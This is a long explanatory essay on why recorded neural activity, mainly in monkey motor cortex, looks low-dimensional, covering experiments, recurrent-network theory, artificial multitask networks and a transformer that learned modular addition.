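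They expect subskills to occupy different parts of state space because, in a recurrent network, the current pattern of activity helps determine the next one. If two subskills passed through nearly the same pattern but had to continue differently, a little noise could switch the network from one course to the other. Keeping the subskills in different locations and along different directions prevents this.

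To test this idea, they measured how much groups of profiles shared dimensions, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The average was 0.85 for the motor units, but for M1 it was only 0.41 in one monkey and 0.51 in the other. Steady forces and fast waves, which probably require different strategies, scored only 0.14 and 0.35. The slowest wave and the slow ramps, which a monkey could track in the same way, scored 0.81 in both animals.

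They also used a variant of PCA that favours components active at only some moments, provided that these describe the data well. This yielded about 26 components in one monkey and 24 in the other, and a typical profile used six or seven of them. During the slowest wave, the components from the slow rising ramp became active as the force rose, and those from the slow falling ramp replaced them as it fell. Force could be decoded almost perfectly from a single direction in state space, but that direction accounted for at most 13 per cent of the variance in one monkey and 7 per cent in the other.

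This account could explain the results of Gallego and colleagues. If the wrist tasks relied on the same subskills, they should have shared most of their dimensions, as the slow wave and the slow ramps did. The account would also explain why dimensionality in the recordings with up to 1,000 electrodes changed little as movements became more complex, if the extra complexity required no new subskills.

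This explanation risks circularity, because one could always infer a shared subskill from shared dimensions and a new subskill from new ones. Amematsro and colleagues admit that subskills are hard to identify from behaviour alone, but they had some independent evidence. For each profile, they fitted a model of error correction and learned force patterns to the monkeys' behaviour, then measured how badly it predicted behaviour in the other profiles. This measure of difference in strategy helped predict how far apart the average M1 patterns were, and in the first monkey it contributed more than the difference in force. For the motor units, only the difference in force was predictive.

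The strongest evidence comes from an upside-down version of the task, in which pressing harder moved the icon down. The researchers also flipped the dot paths, so the monkeys produced almost the same forces but had to correct their errors in the opposite direction. In both versions, the population's activity followed a trajectory of nearly the same shape, but in a different place and along partly different directions. In a control experiment, one monkey had to press up to 67 per cent harder to raise the icon by the same amount. The forces then differed far more than between the normal and upside-down versions, yet the activity changed much less. The upside-down version used dots of a different colour, which might have affected M1 directly, though the researchers think this unlikely.

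### Does the result break the ceiling?

Finding more than 75 dimensions for a single direction of force need not contradict the task-simplicity argument, because neural task complexity (NTC) does not count physical degrees of freedom and it rises with the length of the recording. The eight reaches that Gao and colleagues analysed gave 4.8 seconds of averaged activity. Trials in the force task lasted from 2.25 to 6 seconds, including a steady period at each end, so 12 profiles give between 27 and 72 seconds.

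Amematsro and colleagues do not give correlation lengths, so the ceiling can only be estimated roughly. Suppose the correlation length in time was 136 milliseconds, the average for the two reaching monkeys. A single trial could then hold between 0.80 × 2.25/0.136 ≈ 13 dimensions and 0.80 × 6/0.136 ≈ 35. If the 12 profiles evoked completely unrelated activity, their dimensions would add up:

$$NTC \approx 12 \times 0.80\,\frac{T}{\tau} \approx 160 \text{ to } 420$$

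The borrowed correlation length is the weakest part of this estimate, because activity probably changes more slowly when a monkey holds a steady force than when it reaches. With a correlation length of 500 milliseconds, the ceiling would fall to between about 43 and 115, which is still at least four times the 10.5 for monkey H during reaching.

The force task was therefore long and varied enough to allow high-dimensional activity, so the experiment does not contradict the bound. It does refute the looser claim that a task with few external variables must produce low-dimensional activity. The motor units were active in the same trials for just as long but needed only four components, so a task that allows high-dimensional activity does not guarantee it. M1's activity was high-dimensional because of how M1 controlled the force.

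The upside-down task is another example. Adding a second version doubles the number of conditions and so doubles the maximum possible dimensionality, although the forces are almost unchanged. M1 activity could have been the same in both versions, but it occupied some of the additional dimensions.

The figure of 75 is not directly comparable with the ceiling, because the NTC limits the participation ratio, whereas Amematsro and colleagues counted the components needed to explain 90 per cent of the variance. The two measures can differ greatly. If each component has 3 per cent less variance than the one before, 76 components are needed to reach 90 per cent, and the participation ratio is about 66. If the variances instead fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on over 130 components, 76 are still needed, but the participation ratio is only about 18.

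A 90 per cent threshold is also sensitive to noise that survives the averaging. In the first monkey, a neuron's range of firing rates was on average 32 times the standard error of its mean rate, and in the second about 13 times. If a typical neuron's standard deviation was a fifth of its range, noise would make up around 2 or 3 per cent of the variance in the first monkey and 16 per cent in the second. Reaching 90 per cent in the second monkey would then require counting noise directions, so the first monkey's count is better evidence.

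The 24 to 26 components that the researchers could clearly resolve are a safer figure. When they extracted more than about 30, the extra components had little variance and no clear structure. A count of 24 to 26 is still at least twice the 10 to 12 dimensions that researchers usually report for M1 during reaching, but the reaching figures mostly come from recordings of about 100 neurons. Recording the same large population during both reaching and force tracking would show how much of the difference comes from the task.

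### Mixed selectivity

In decision tasks, the number of conditions often sets a clear upper limit on the dimensionality of neural activity. Whether activity reaches that limit depends on how neurons combine the task's variables. Suppose a monkey sees object A or B and must apply rule 1 or 2. The table gives the responses of three imaginary neurons in the four conditions.

| Condition | Neuron for the object | Neuron for the rule | Neuron for one combination |
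|---|---|---|---|
| A, rule 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, rule 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, rule 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, rule 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With only the object and rule neurons, the four conditions form the corners of a square, so the activity is two-dimensional. Adding the combination neuron lifts one corner out of the plane and makes the activity three-dimensional, which is the maximum for four points.

Neurons that respond to combinations of task variables have mixed selectivity. Such a neuron adds a dimension only if its response is not just the sum of a separate effect for each variable. A neuron that fired once for object B and once more for rule 2 would respond to both variables, but it would leave the four points, one for each pairing of object and rule, in a plane.

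The extra dimension matters for any neuron that takes a weighted sum of this activity and fires when the sum exceeds a threshold. If such a neuron receives only the object and rule signals, it cannot respond only to "A, rule 2" and "B, rule 1", because no straight line separates those two opposite corners of the square from the other two. If it also receives the combination neuron's response, it can do this by adding the object and rule signals and subtracting twice the combination response. High-dimensional activity therefore lets a simple readout produce many different responses to the same set of conditions.

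Rigotti and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, looked for this in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and decisions. They analysed 237 neurons from two monkeys that had to remember two objects and the order in which they appeared. In one version of the task, the monkeys judged whether a later sequence matched, and in the other they reproduced the sequence with eye movements. Four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two task versions gave 24 conditions.

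If each neuron's response had been a sum of separate effects, the responses to those conditions would have spanned at most seven dimensions: one for the version and three for each of the two objects. Rigotti and colleagues measured dimensionality by counting the ways a simple readout could divide the conditions into two groups, a number that grows exponentially with the dimension. They found that the dimensionality was close to its maximum of 24. To estimate it for large populations, they had to add artificial neurons, made by swapping the object labels in real neurons' responses.

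When dimensionality reaches the maximum set by the number of conditions, it is usually a sign that the task is limiting it. Here it also reflects a property of the circuit, which could have represented both objects and the version of the task with only seven dimensions. An experimenter who sees only that dimensionality matches the maximum could easily miss this.

Dimensionality fell when the monkeys made mistakes, although the objects they had seen could still be decoded from the activity. The monkeys had apparently kept the information but lost the mixed responses that would have made it easy to use. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* later reported a similar effect in mice that had to combine two visual cues to decide which way to turn. In the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, each cell carried 86 per cent less information about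 the combination on error trials than on correct ones. Both results are correlations, so a lapse of attention could have weakened the mixed responses and independently caused the errors.

High dimensionality also has a drawback, because a readout that depends on particular combinations may fail on a new combination. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, monkeys judged whether two numbers were the same or different. Prefrontal activity first represented the numbers and details such as their order. It then moved into a low-dimensional subspace that represented only the decision, and this signal generalised to number pairs not used to find it. The same area can therefore look high- or low-dimensional at different moments in a trial.

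### Learning new objects

The ceiling in Rigotti's task was fixed, because the monkeys had learned all 24 conditions beforehand. *Dimensionality, information and learning in prefrontal cortex* (Bartolo, Saunders and colleagues, 2020) examined what happens when an animal keeps learning something new. Two monkeys chose between an image on the left and one on the right, and each block of 80 trials introduced two images they had never seen. In "What" blocks, one image brought a reward 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, wherever they appeared. In "Where" blocks, the reward depended in the same way on whether the monkey looked left or right. Partway through every block, the better option became the worse one.

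The researchers recorded between 585 and 1,026 neurons at a time with 768 electrodes. They averaged the activity for each combination of two time windows, two choices, two periods (before and after the reversal) and 24 blocks, which gave 192 activity patterns. There were always more neurons than patterns, so the number of patterns limited how many dimensions the activity could have. It took 25 dimensions to explain 80 per cent of the variance and 52 to explain 90 per cent.

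Much of this activity was the same for both choices. To isolate the part that differed, Bartolo and colleagues subtracted the pattern for one choice from that for the other, which halved the maximum possible number of dimensions to 96. They then needed 28 dimensions to explain 80 per cent of the variance. They needed 20 for What blocks alone and 14 for Where blocks alone, each out of a possible 48.

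Dimensionality kept growing as the researchers included more blocks, and it grew faster for What blocks than for Where blocks. This fits the task design, because every What block involved new objects while every Where block involved the same two eye movements. Noise alone would produce some growth, since each block's averages contain fresh noise. But the Where blocks were equally long and numerous, so noise or gradual drift in the recordings does not easily explain the faster growth for What blocks.

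In the first few trials of a What block, activity barely distinguished the two choices. The difference emerged as the monkeys learned which image was better, so the new patterns were not simply responses to new pictures. The gap in dimensionality between the block types is less robust. Most of it came from the strongest component, possibly because a strong left-right signal, common to all the Where blocks, concentrated their variance in one direction. Without that component, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

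Bartolo and colleagues endorse the task-simplicity argument and conclude that in natural behaviour neural activity "would necessarily explore higher dimensional space". Their results support a weaker claim. Neural activity gained new dimensions when monkeys learned about new objects, but mostly reused old ones when they relearned the value of familiar movements. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (2026) found the same kind of reuse in monkeys that switched between tasks. Information about stimuli and actions stayed in subspaces that the tasks shared, and the animals engaged whichever subspaces the current task required. Richer behaviour raises the maximum possible dimensionality, but activity may stay well below that maximum if an animal can meet new demands by recombining old patterns.

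## Could the circuit or the recording, not the task, explain low dimensionality?

An animal may keep recombining old patterns of activity because they are good enough for a new task, or because its neurons cannot easily produce others. Recording neurons during more tasks may not distinguish these possibilities, since an animal that succeeds with old patterns does not need to produce new ones. A task that the animal cannot do with the old patterns would be a better test.

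### Moving a cursor with unfamiliar patterns

Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, built such a task with a brain–computer interface, a device that moves a cursor according to an animal's neural activity. Two monkeys steered the cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets, using the activity of 85 to 91 units in primary motor cortex (M1). The researchers wrote the rule that turned this activity into cursor movement, so they knew which patterns would succeed and could change the rule.

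Each day began with a rule that the monkey could use well. Factor analysis summarised the activity of all the units as amounts of ten patterns, which captured the main ways the units rose and fell together. A decoder converted these amounts into the cursor's horizontal and vertical velocity. Sadtler and colleagues called the space of these patterns the intrinsic manifold, but ten is its embedding dimension, not its intrinsic dimension, because factor analysis finds flat spaces.

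During the session, the researchers changed the rule in one of two ways. After a within-manifold change, the same ten patterns controlled the cursor but moved it in different directions. An outside-manifold change altered how the units contributed to the patterns, so good control now required combinations of activity that the monkey did not normally produce. Suppose two units always rise and fall together, and raising both moves the cursor right. After a within-manifold change, raising both might move the cursor left. After an outside-manifold change, the cursor might follow the difference between the two units, so the monkey would have to raise one while lowering the other.

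The monkeys generally regained good control after within-manifold changes (42 sessions), but their performance stayed poor after outside-manifold changes (54 sessions). After practising a within-manifold change, the monkeys briefly did worse when the researchers restored the original rule, which suggests they had learned something and had to undo it. Outside-manifold changes left no such after-effect. The monkeys also got no better at learning over the course of the study.

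Outside-manifold changes were initially about as hard as within-manifold changes. Both caused about the same initial drop in performance, the angles between the old and new rules were similar, and individual units would have had to change their preferred directions by similar amounts. The monkeys hardly moved their hands in either case.

A simple task can explain why activity stays in a few dimensions when nothing rewards greater variety, but not why monkeys fail to produce new patterns when their reward depends on doing so. The targets and the two directions of cursor movement were the same under both kinds of change, so the difference in learning probably comes from the circuit.

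The experiment is weaker evidence of how many dimensions the circuit can use, because an outside-manifold change required different directions in state space, not more of them. The researchers also estimated the manifold while the monkeys were doing very little, and richer behaviour might have revealed patterns beyond the ten. Sadtler and colleagues decline to give a "true" dimensionality for M1, partly because it probably depends on what the animal is doing and perhaps on its skill. Their daily estimates ranged from 4 to 16 and averaged about ten.

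The constraint also seems to loosen with practice. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* cites evidence that animals can learn outside-manifold rules if training lasts several days and proceeds in small steps. Its simulations suggest that a sudden change fails because the network must learn to convert errors on the screen into the right corrections to its own activity, and it cannot do so if its existing patterns hardly overlap with the ones that control the cursor. Intermediate rules, each overlapping with the last, could let it learn this conversion gradually. If so, the circuit may already be able to produce the new patterns but lack a usable error signal to guide it to them within a single session.

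In a later experiment reported by Carnegie Mellon University, researchers used a brain–computer interface to challenge animals to run a natural sequence of motor cortex activity backwards. The animals could not, even with visual feedback and a reward. Task simplicity cannot account for this failure, because a trajectory occupies the same dimensions and changes just as smoothly in either direction. Its participation ratio and neural task complexity (NTC) would therefore be the same both ways. Circuits can evidently constrain activity in ways that counting dimensions would not reveal.

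### How strong connections lower dimensionality

A circuit can concentrate activity in a few patterns without any special design if its neurons excite and inhibit one another strongly. Suppose a pattern of activity passes through the connections and returns at half its strength. A steady input in that pattern then builds up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., or twice its original size. If 90 per cent returns each time, it builds up to ten times. When connections are strong, the patterns that return at the greatest strength therefore have much more variance than the others, which lowers the participation ratio.

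If something other than the task limits dimensionality, the limit should appear even when an animal has no task. In *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026) analysed 26 half-hour recordings from mice that faced a blank grey screen and could run on a treadmill. Probes in up to six visual areas recorded 125 to 520 neurons per session. The researchers used a statistical model to divide each session into 5 to 11 recurring states with distinct firing rates, then measured dimensionality within each state.

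They wrote the participation ratio as

$$PR = \frac{N}{1 + v^2 + (N-1)(m^2 + s^2)}$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons and $v$ measures how unequal their variances are. The other two terms describe the covariances between pairs of neurons, relative to the average variance: $m$ is their mean and $s$ is their standard deviation. A large $m$ means that the whole population tends to rise and fall together. A large $s$ means that some pairs vary together and others vary in opposition.

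Within states, $s$ was far larger than $m$. Most pairs were only weakly correlated, but even if $m$ is zero, an $s$ of 0.05 limits 10,000 equally variable neurons to a participation ratio of about 385.

Dahmen and colleagues attribute the wide spread of covariances to recurrent connections. Two neurons influence each other through a direct connection, if there is one, and through chains of other neurons. Strong connections let the longer chains matter, and because these chains differ from pair to pair, so do the covariances. The researchers summarise the overall strength of this feedback by a number $R$, the recurrency. At $R = 0$ the neurons do not interact, and at $R = 1$ the feedback becomes unstable. For a large network, their theory gives

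$$\frac{PR}{N} = (1 - R^2)^2$$

The ratio is 56 per cent at an $R$ of 0.5, 13 per cent at 0.8 and 3.6 per cent at 0.9. In the mouse data, the inferred $R$ was above 0.8 in 93 per cent of the states and above 0.9 in 17 per cent. The results were similar across the six visual areas and across the layers of cortex. Recordings of up to 13,399 neurons in frontal cortex were used to check the method of extrapolating to larger populations. $R$ appeared slightly lower there, but differences in recording technique make the two regions hard to compare.

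Near $R = 1$, small changes in feedback have large effects. Raising $R$ from 0.2 to 0.25 lowers the participation ratio by 5 per cent, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.85 lowers it by about 40 per cent. A neuron's responsiveness depends on how active it already is, so the effective strength of the connections, and with it the dimensionality, should vary between states. Dahmen and colleagues did find that the dimensionalities of two states in the same session typically differed by about half their average or more. States in which inhibitory neurons fired faster tended to have fewer dimensions, which the researchers had predicted from measured connections between pairs of cells in mouse cortex.

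The values of $R$ are less direct evidence than they may seem, because the researchers inferred them from the same covariances that determine the participation ratio. Inputs from elsewhere in the brain could also produce covariances. Even when the researchers attributed every broadly shared component of the activity to such inputs, in one version of the model, they still needed strong feedback to reproduce the observed spread.

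Strong feedback is therefore a plausible reason why the participation ratio is low relative to the number of neurons. But it does not explain counts as low as those in Gao and colleagues' survey, where the highest was 12. When Dahmen and colleagues extrapolated to circuits of 10,000 neurons, dimensionality was still at least in the hundreds. If other areas resemble mouse visual cortex, feedback allows far more dimensions than most experiments have found, so something else must also be reducing dimensionality.

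### Random networks over a short time

Recurrent connections can affect dimensionality even if they are not organised for a particular computation. Zhao and colleagues asked whether a network with random connections would produce activity as low-dimensional as that of the reaching monkeys. They drew the strength of every connection from a bell curve centred on zero, and gave each neuron a constant random input to represent the animal's current situation, or "behavioural context". If the connections are strong enough, activity in such a network keeps fluctuating irregularly.

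Over an unlimited time, these fluctuations explore a fixed fraction of the possible dimensions. A real recording lasts for a limited time $T$, and Zhao and colleagues worked out what this does to the count. If $D_\infty$ is the participation ratio over an unlimited time and $\rho(\Delta t)$ is the correlation between activity patterns separated by $\Delta t$, then the ratio in a window of length $T$ is approximately given by

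$$\frac{1}{D_T} = \frac{1}{D_\infty} + \frac{1}{T}\int_{-T}^{T}\left(1 - \frac{|\Delta t|}{T}\right)\rho(\Delta t)^2\, d\Delta t$$

The integral measures how much the moments in the recording resemble one another. In a very short window, all the patterns are nearly the same and $D_T$ is close to 1. In a window much longer than the correlation length $\tau$, the formula becomes

$$\frac{1}{D_T} \approx \frac{1}{D_\infty} + \frac{\tau}{T}$$

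The reciprocal of the measured dimensionality equals the reciprocal of the long-run dimensionality plus $\tau/T$, the correlation length divided by the recording time. Here $\tau$ follows Zhao and colleagues' definition, which gives 158 milliseconds for monkey H. The formula has the same form as Chun and colleagues' correction for a limited number of stimuli, with $T/\tau$ in place of the number of stimuli.

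The table shows what the approximation gives for two circuits with very different long-run dimensionalities, and for an unlimited number of independent neurons.

| Recording time, $T/\tau$ | $D_\infty = 10$ | $D_\infty = 50$ | Independent neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 10 |
| 100 | 9.1 | 33 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 48 | 1,000 |

A single reach lasts about four correlation lengths. Over that time, a circuit limited to ten dimensions looks almost the same as one with no limit. Telling them apart easily would take about 100 correlation lengths, or 16 seconds for monkey H, and the monkey would have to stay in the same behavioural context throughout.

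Zhao and colleagues compared random networks of 800 neurons with Gao and colleagues' measurements of segments of single reaches. They read the data points off the published graph and converted the time axis to their own definition of $\tau$. For windows shorter than the correlation length, the model did not match the data, which they attribute to details of single neurons that the model leaves out. For longer windows, the networks' dimensionality was as low as that measured in the monkeys.

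This agreement is weak evidence that motor cortex is randomly connected, because the theory allows a range of only about three dimensions at these durations and independent neurons would give similar values. The lowest values also require an input almost strong enough to make the fluctuations die out, where the theory is least reliable.

Another mismatch is that the model describes fluctuations around a steady state, whereas the monkeys' data were averages over many repetitions of a movement. Averaging would remove any fluctuations that differed from one reach to the next, so the two participation ratios may agree even though they describe different kinds of activity.

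If even a random network has only about four dimensions when observed for 600 milliseconds, finding four dimensions in recordings from a monkey is no reason to think that its circuit has a special low-dimensional organisation.

It also shows that the task and the recording are hard to separate as explanations, because the $T$ in this formula is the same $T$ as in the NTC. An experimenter can record ongoing activity for another hour, but a reach ends when the hand arrives, so a longer recording would require a longer movement, which is a different task.

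### Tests that could reveal the wiring

Because dimensionality over a short time is so uninformative, Zhao and colleagues calculated other predictions for a random network. One is that as the input gets stronger, the long-run dimensionality of the fluctuations should first rise, by around 50 per cent in their example, and then fall. A weak input mainly dampens the strongest fluctuations, which makes the variance more even across directions. A strong input pushes many neurons towards their maximum or minimum rates, where they hardly respond to one another. This rise and fall would be easier to detect than an exact number of dimensions, but would still require long recordings in a constant context.

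Comparing two contexts may be more practical. In a random network, the average activity patterns in the two contexts should be about as similar as the inputs that cause them. This depends mostly on how single neurons respond, so it is a poor test of the wiring. The directions of the fluctuations around those averages are more revealing. Zhao and colleagues measure how well two sets of fluctuations line up by

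$$OS = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_1^2)\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_2^2)}}$$

where $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ are the tables of covariances between neurons in each context, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a table's diagonal entries. The value is 1 if the fluctuations have the same shape and orientation, and 0 if they share no dimensions. With strong inputs, it should fall well below 1 even when the inputs have a correlation of about 0.95. If the fluctuations in a real circuit stayed aligned while the input changed, its wiring would probably have some structure that holds them in place. Experimenters could control the inputs with optogenetics, which uses light to activate chosen neurons.

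The last prediction is about how the average patterns spread out as an animal encounters more contexts. It uses the same formula as before, with the number of contexts in place of $T/\tau$. Zhao and colleagues compared this prediction with Bartolo and colleagues' recordings from monkeys learning about new images, counting two contexts for each block of trials because each block introduced two images. The data were close to the prediction for a random network. But the monkeys' figures were counts of the components that explain 80 per cent of the variance, not participation ratios, and Zhao and colleagues pooled four experimental conditions. The comparison shows that random wiring gives roughly the right range, but not why some conditions produced more dimensions than others.

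### Smoothing and averaging

The number of dimensions also depends on how experimenters prepare the data. They usually divide a recording into time steps and count each neuron's spikes in every step. If the steps are only a few milliseconds long, two neurons that respond to the same signal will rarely spike in the same step, and their activity will look almost unrelated. With half-second steps, their counts will rise and fall together. Longer steps therefore reveal stronger correlations and give fewer dimensions. When Humphries lengthened the time step in data from 95 neurons in the motor system of the sea slug *Aplysia*, PCA needed fewer components to explain 80 or 90 per cent of the variance.

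In the recording of 10,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex, 128 components explained most of the shared variance. He concludes that this number could be too low or too high, depending on which quantity one wants to know. The microscope took only two frames per second, so activity on the timescale of individual spikes might have many more dimensions. But the method counted linear dimensions, so the intrinsic dimension might be much lower.

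Smoothing lowers the expected dimensionality by an amount we can calculate. If both the correlation curve and the smoothing filter are Gaussian, a filter with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ increases the correlation length (as Gao and colleagues define it) from $\tau$ to $\sqrt{\tau^2 + 4\sigma^2}$. If the correlation length is 120 milliseconds before smoothing, a 20-millisecond filter raises it to 126 milliseconds and lowers the expected dimensionality of a 600-millisecond reach only from 4.0 to 3.8. A 100-millisecond filter would raise the correlation length to 233 milliseconds and lower the dimensionality to about two, even though the monkey and the task were the same.

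The length of the time step does not always have a large effect on measured dimensionality. Dahmen and colleagues repeated their analysis with steps of 50, 100 and 200 milliseconds and got broadly similar results. They had corrected for the limited number of samples and used the participation ratio, which is less sensitive to noise than a variance threshold.

Trial averaging can have a much greater effect. Suppose that activity varies with the task along five directions, each with a variance of 1, and varies for unrelated reasons along 50 others, each with a variance of 0.2. In single trials, the participation ratio is 15²/7, or about 32. One of the reaching monkeys completed 145 trials in each direction. Averaging over that many trials divides the unrelated variance by 145 and lowers the participation ratio to 5.1. The average is a good summary of how the neurons represent the task, but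 it removes most of the dimensions that the circuit was using at any moment.

Both averaging and pooling assume that the activity keeps the same structure throughout the recording. Humphries warns that this structure may change, because learning and neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust how neurons respond) alter the effective connections between neurons. Anaesthesia could also explain some of the low dimensionality in recordings from anaesthetised monkeys, because most anaesthetics make large groups of neurons switch on and off together.

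### A fact about the brain or a convenience?

Given how much these choices matter, a low count may not describe the brain at all. Humphries distinguishes two views. Under the weak principle, dimension reduction is a convenient way to summarise the activity of many neurons over a short time, and the summary need not correspond to anything the brain uses. Under the strong principle, the circuit itself computes with a few signals, which its many unreliable neurons carry jointly. A neuron that fires before a left turn would then contribute a lot to the joint activity that represents "left", but would not represent it by itself.

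The strong principle requires low dimensionality, but finding it is not enough to establish the principle, because a simple task, a short recording or heavy averaging could also produce it. Humphries therefore looks for evidence that does not depend on the number of dimensions measured. Many circuits keep working after experimenters destroy a few of their neurons, as expected if the important signals were spread over the whole population. In monkey motor cortex, the low-dimensional signals for different reaches can stay stable for weeks to years, although synapses keep changing. He also cites Sadtler and colleagues' cursor experiment, but would find it more persuasive if natural learning were shown to have the same constraint.

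The most direct evidence comes from manipulating neural activity. Humphries describes an experiment in which researchers looked for neurons that influence whether a leech's nervous system produces the rhythm for swimming or for crawling. Some single neurons fired very differently before the two behaviours, but stimulating or suppressing them had no effect on the outcome. Another neuron contributed most to separating the two behaviours in the population's low-dimensional activity, and manipulating it strongly biased the choice. Such results are still hard to interpret, because a disturbance in one part of a nervous system can spread to others.

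Several facts fit the strong principle less well. Mouse cortex contains more than a hundred genetically distinct types of neuron, and the individual branches of a neuron can perform computations. A network of simple, identical units can produce low-dimensional activity without either feature. The responses of mouse visual cortex to thousands of images are also not low-dimensional in any obvious sense. Humphries concludes that both principles hold in the brain. The evidence for the strong principle is best in systems that control simple movements or track a simple quantity such as heading, while the visual system must represent an enormous variety of scenes.

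Motor cortex falls between the two sides of this division. The monkeys with the cursor could not readily produce activity outside their existing patterns, which supports the idea that those patterns reflect how the circuit works. But Amematsro and colleagues clearly resolved 24 to 26 components in monkeys that only pushed on a handle. The connections in motor cortex may make some patterns much easier to produce than others without limiting activity to the ten or so components that experimenters usually find.

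## What do artificial networks trained on simple tasks show?

The cause of low dimensionality in motor cortex recordings is uncertain partly because experimenters record only a tiny fraction of the neurons. In an artificial neural network, researchers can read the activity of every unit at every moment, so unrecorded units cannot explain low dimensionality. They can also train new copies of the network on any task they choose.

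### Twenty laboratory tasks

Fadanni and colleagues, who found a high intrinsic dimension in mouse visual cortex, applied the same method to recurrent networks. They used 20 tasks modelled on experiments with monkeys and trained ten networks separately on each task. Each network had 256 recurrent units. It received one or two stimuli, each a direction on a circle, and a signal that indicated when to wait and when to respond. It then had to output a direction. The researchers recorded all the recurrent units over 200 trials.

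| Task | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|
| Respond towards or away from a stimulus | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| Choose the stronger of two stimuli shown together | mostly 2 to 3 |
| Choose the stronger of two stimuli shown in turn | mostly 3.5 to 4 |
| Judge whether two stimuli match | mostly about 2.5 |

These numbers can be understood from the simplest task, in which the network has to respond in the direction of a stimulus as soon as it appears. Before the stimulus, the units are silent, so the activity is a single point in state space. The stimulus then drives the activity towards a ring of stable states, one for each response angle. The paths from the point to the ring form a cone. Any state on the cone has two coordinates, the response angle and how far the activity has moved from silence towards the ring. Holding an angle would need only one dimension, and switching the response on adds the second.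 The estimated dimension of the activity in one such network was 2.35.

When two stimuli appear in turn, the network must store the first direction until the second arrives. Trials that end in the same response then reach it by different paths, which thickens the surface of the cone. Activity also returns to silence by a different path from the one it took outwards, which thickens the surface slightly more.

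Two linear measures of dimension, the number of significant PCA directions and the participation ratio, varied much more than the intrinsic dimension between networks trained on the same task. The cone tilts through state space, and for the network with an intrinsic dimension of 2.35, a test that compares the PCA variances with those of shuffled data found seven significant directions. The first held 64 per cent of the variance, so the participation ratio could not exceed about 2.4. Fadanni and colleagues conclude that the simplicity of the tasks is directly responsible for the low intrinsic dimension.

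That conclusion is right, but the simplest tasks almost guarantee it. In those tasks, apart from noise, the state of the network depends only on the stimulus angle and the time since the stimulus appeared, so the intrinsic dimension cannot exceed two, however the network is wired. The tasks with two stimuli vary both angles, the relative strength of the stimuli and time, which allows about four dimensions, and the networks that received the stimuli one after the other came close to that. The experiment confirms that a simple task produces a low intrinsic dimension, but it does not show how high a dimension the same 256 units could reach in a more complex task.

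### One network, many tasks

In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained a single recurrent network on 20 related tasks. Its units formed clusters, and silencing a cluster impaired only the tasks that shared some feature of the computation. To find out why, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo trained similar networks on 15 tasks in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024). They located each network's fixed points, which are states where the activity would stay if the input did not change.

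After studying networks that had each learned a single task, researchers trained one network on two. In both tasks, the network received a direction, retained it through a delay and then responded, either in that direction or in the opposite one, depending on the task. An input indicating the current task set a different starting state for each task, so the same stimulus led to different states. Both tasks then used the same ring of fixed points to store the response angle. When the delay ended, the ring rotated into directions in activity space that affected the output units.

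Networks trained on 15 tasks showed the same reuse. Tasks that required memory of an exact direction shared a ring, and those that required only its category shared two stable states. Tasks with little in common shared much less. For example, activity for responding immediately towards a stimulus and activity for responding away from it after a delay occupied mostly separate subspaces. Silencing one cluster of units impaired only the tasks with a delayed response.

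A network therefore needs new dimensions for a new kind of computation, but it can often perform a new task with the dimensions it already has. Networks nearly ten times as large, trained without noise, also shared their fixed points, so limited capacity does not explain the reuse. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes a similar pattern in 20 networks, each trained on five kinds of choice. The networks used largely overlapping subspaces for four of these, although choosing among three options required an extra dimension. For the fifth, in which the options appeared one after another, they used a subspace nearly at right angles to the rest. The monkeys in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* also reused subspaces between tasks.

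These experiments may overstate how much reuse to expect, because their tasks combine a few common parts, such as remembering a direction or reversing it. A network trained on fifteen unrelated tasks would probably reuse less.

Even a complete recording can leave the computation uncertain. *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (2026) describes two small linear networks that produce exactly the same activity from the same starting point. Only one of them has a connection from unit y to unit x, so a small push to y changes x only in that network. Every measure of dimensionality would give the same result for both, since their undisturbed activity is identical.

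### Addition on a circle

Interventions are routine in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Its best-known toy task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, to add numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping around at 113. A transformer converts each item of input, called a token, into a list of numbers. Attention heads then move information between tokens, and layers of neurons called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the result. This transformer had one attention layer and one MLP layer, with 128 numbers per token and 512 MLP neurons. It first memorised the 30 per cent of sums in its training set. It began to answer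 the other sums correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training set, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out the method it had learned. The network places each number $a$ on a circle, at the angle $wa$:

$$a \;\mapsto\; (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

Here $k$ is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle. The attention and MLP layers combine the positions of $a$ and $b$ with the standard identity

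$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$

and a matching one for the sine, which amounts to adding the two angles. Finally, the network gives each possible answer $c$ a score proportional to $\cos w(a+b-c)$. This is largest when $c$ is the correct answer, and the wrapping around comes free with the circle.

One circle would not separate the answers well, because the correct answer would score 1 and the closest wrong one 0.998. The network used five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Two answers that are close together on one circle are usually far apart on another. If the five circles count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

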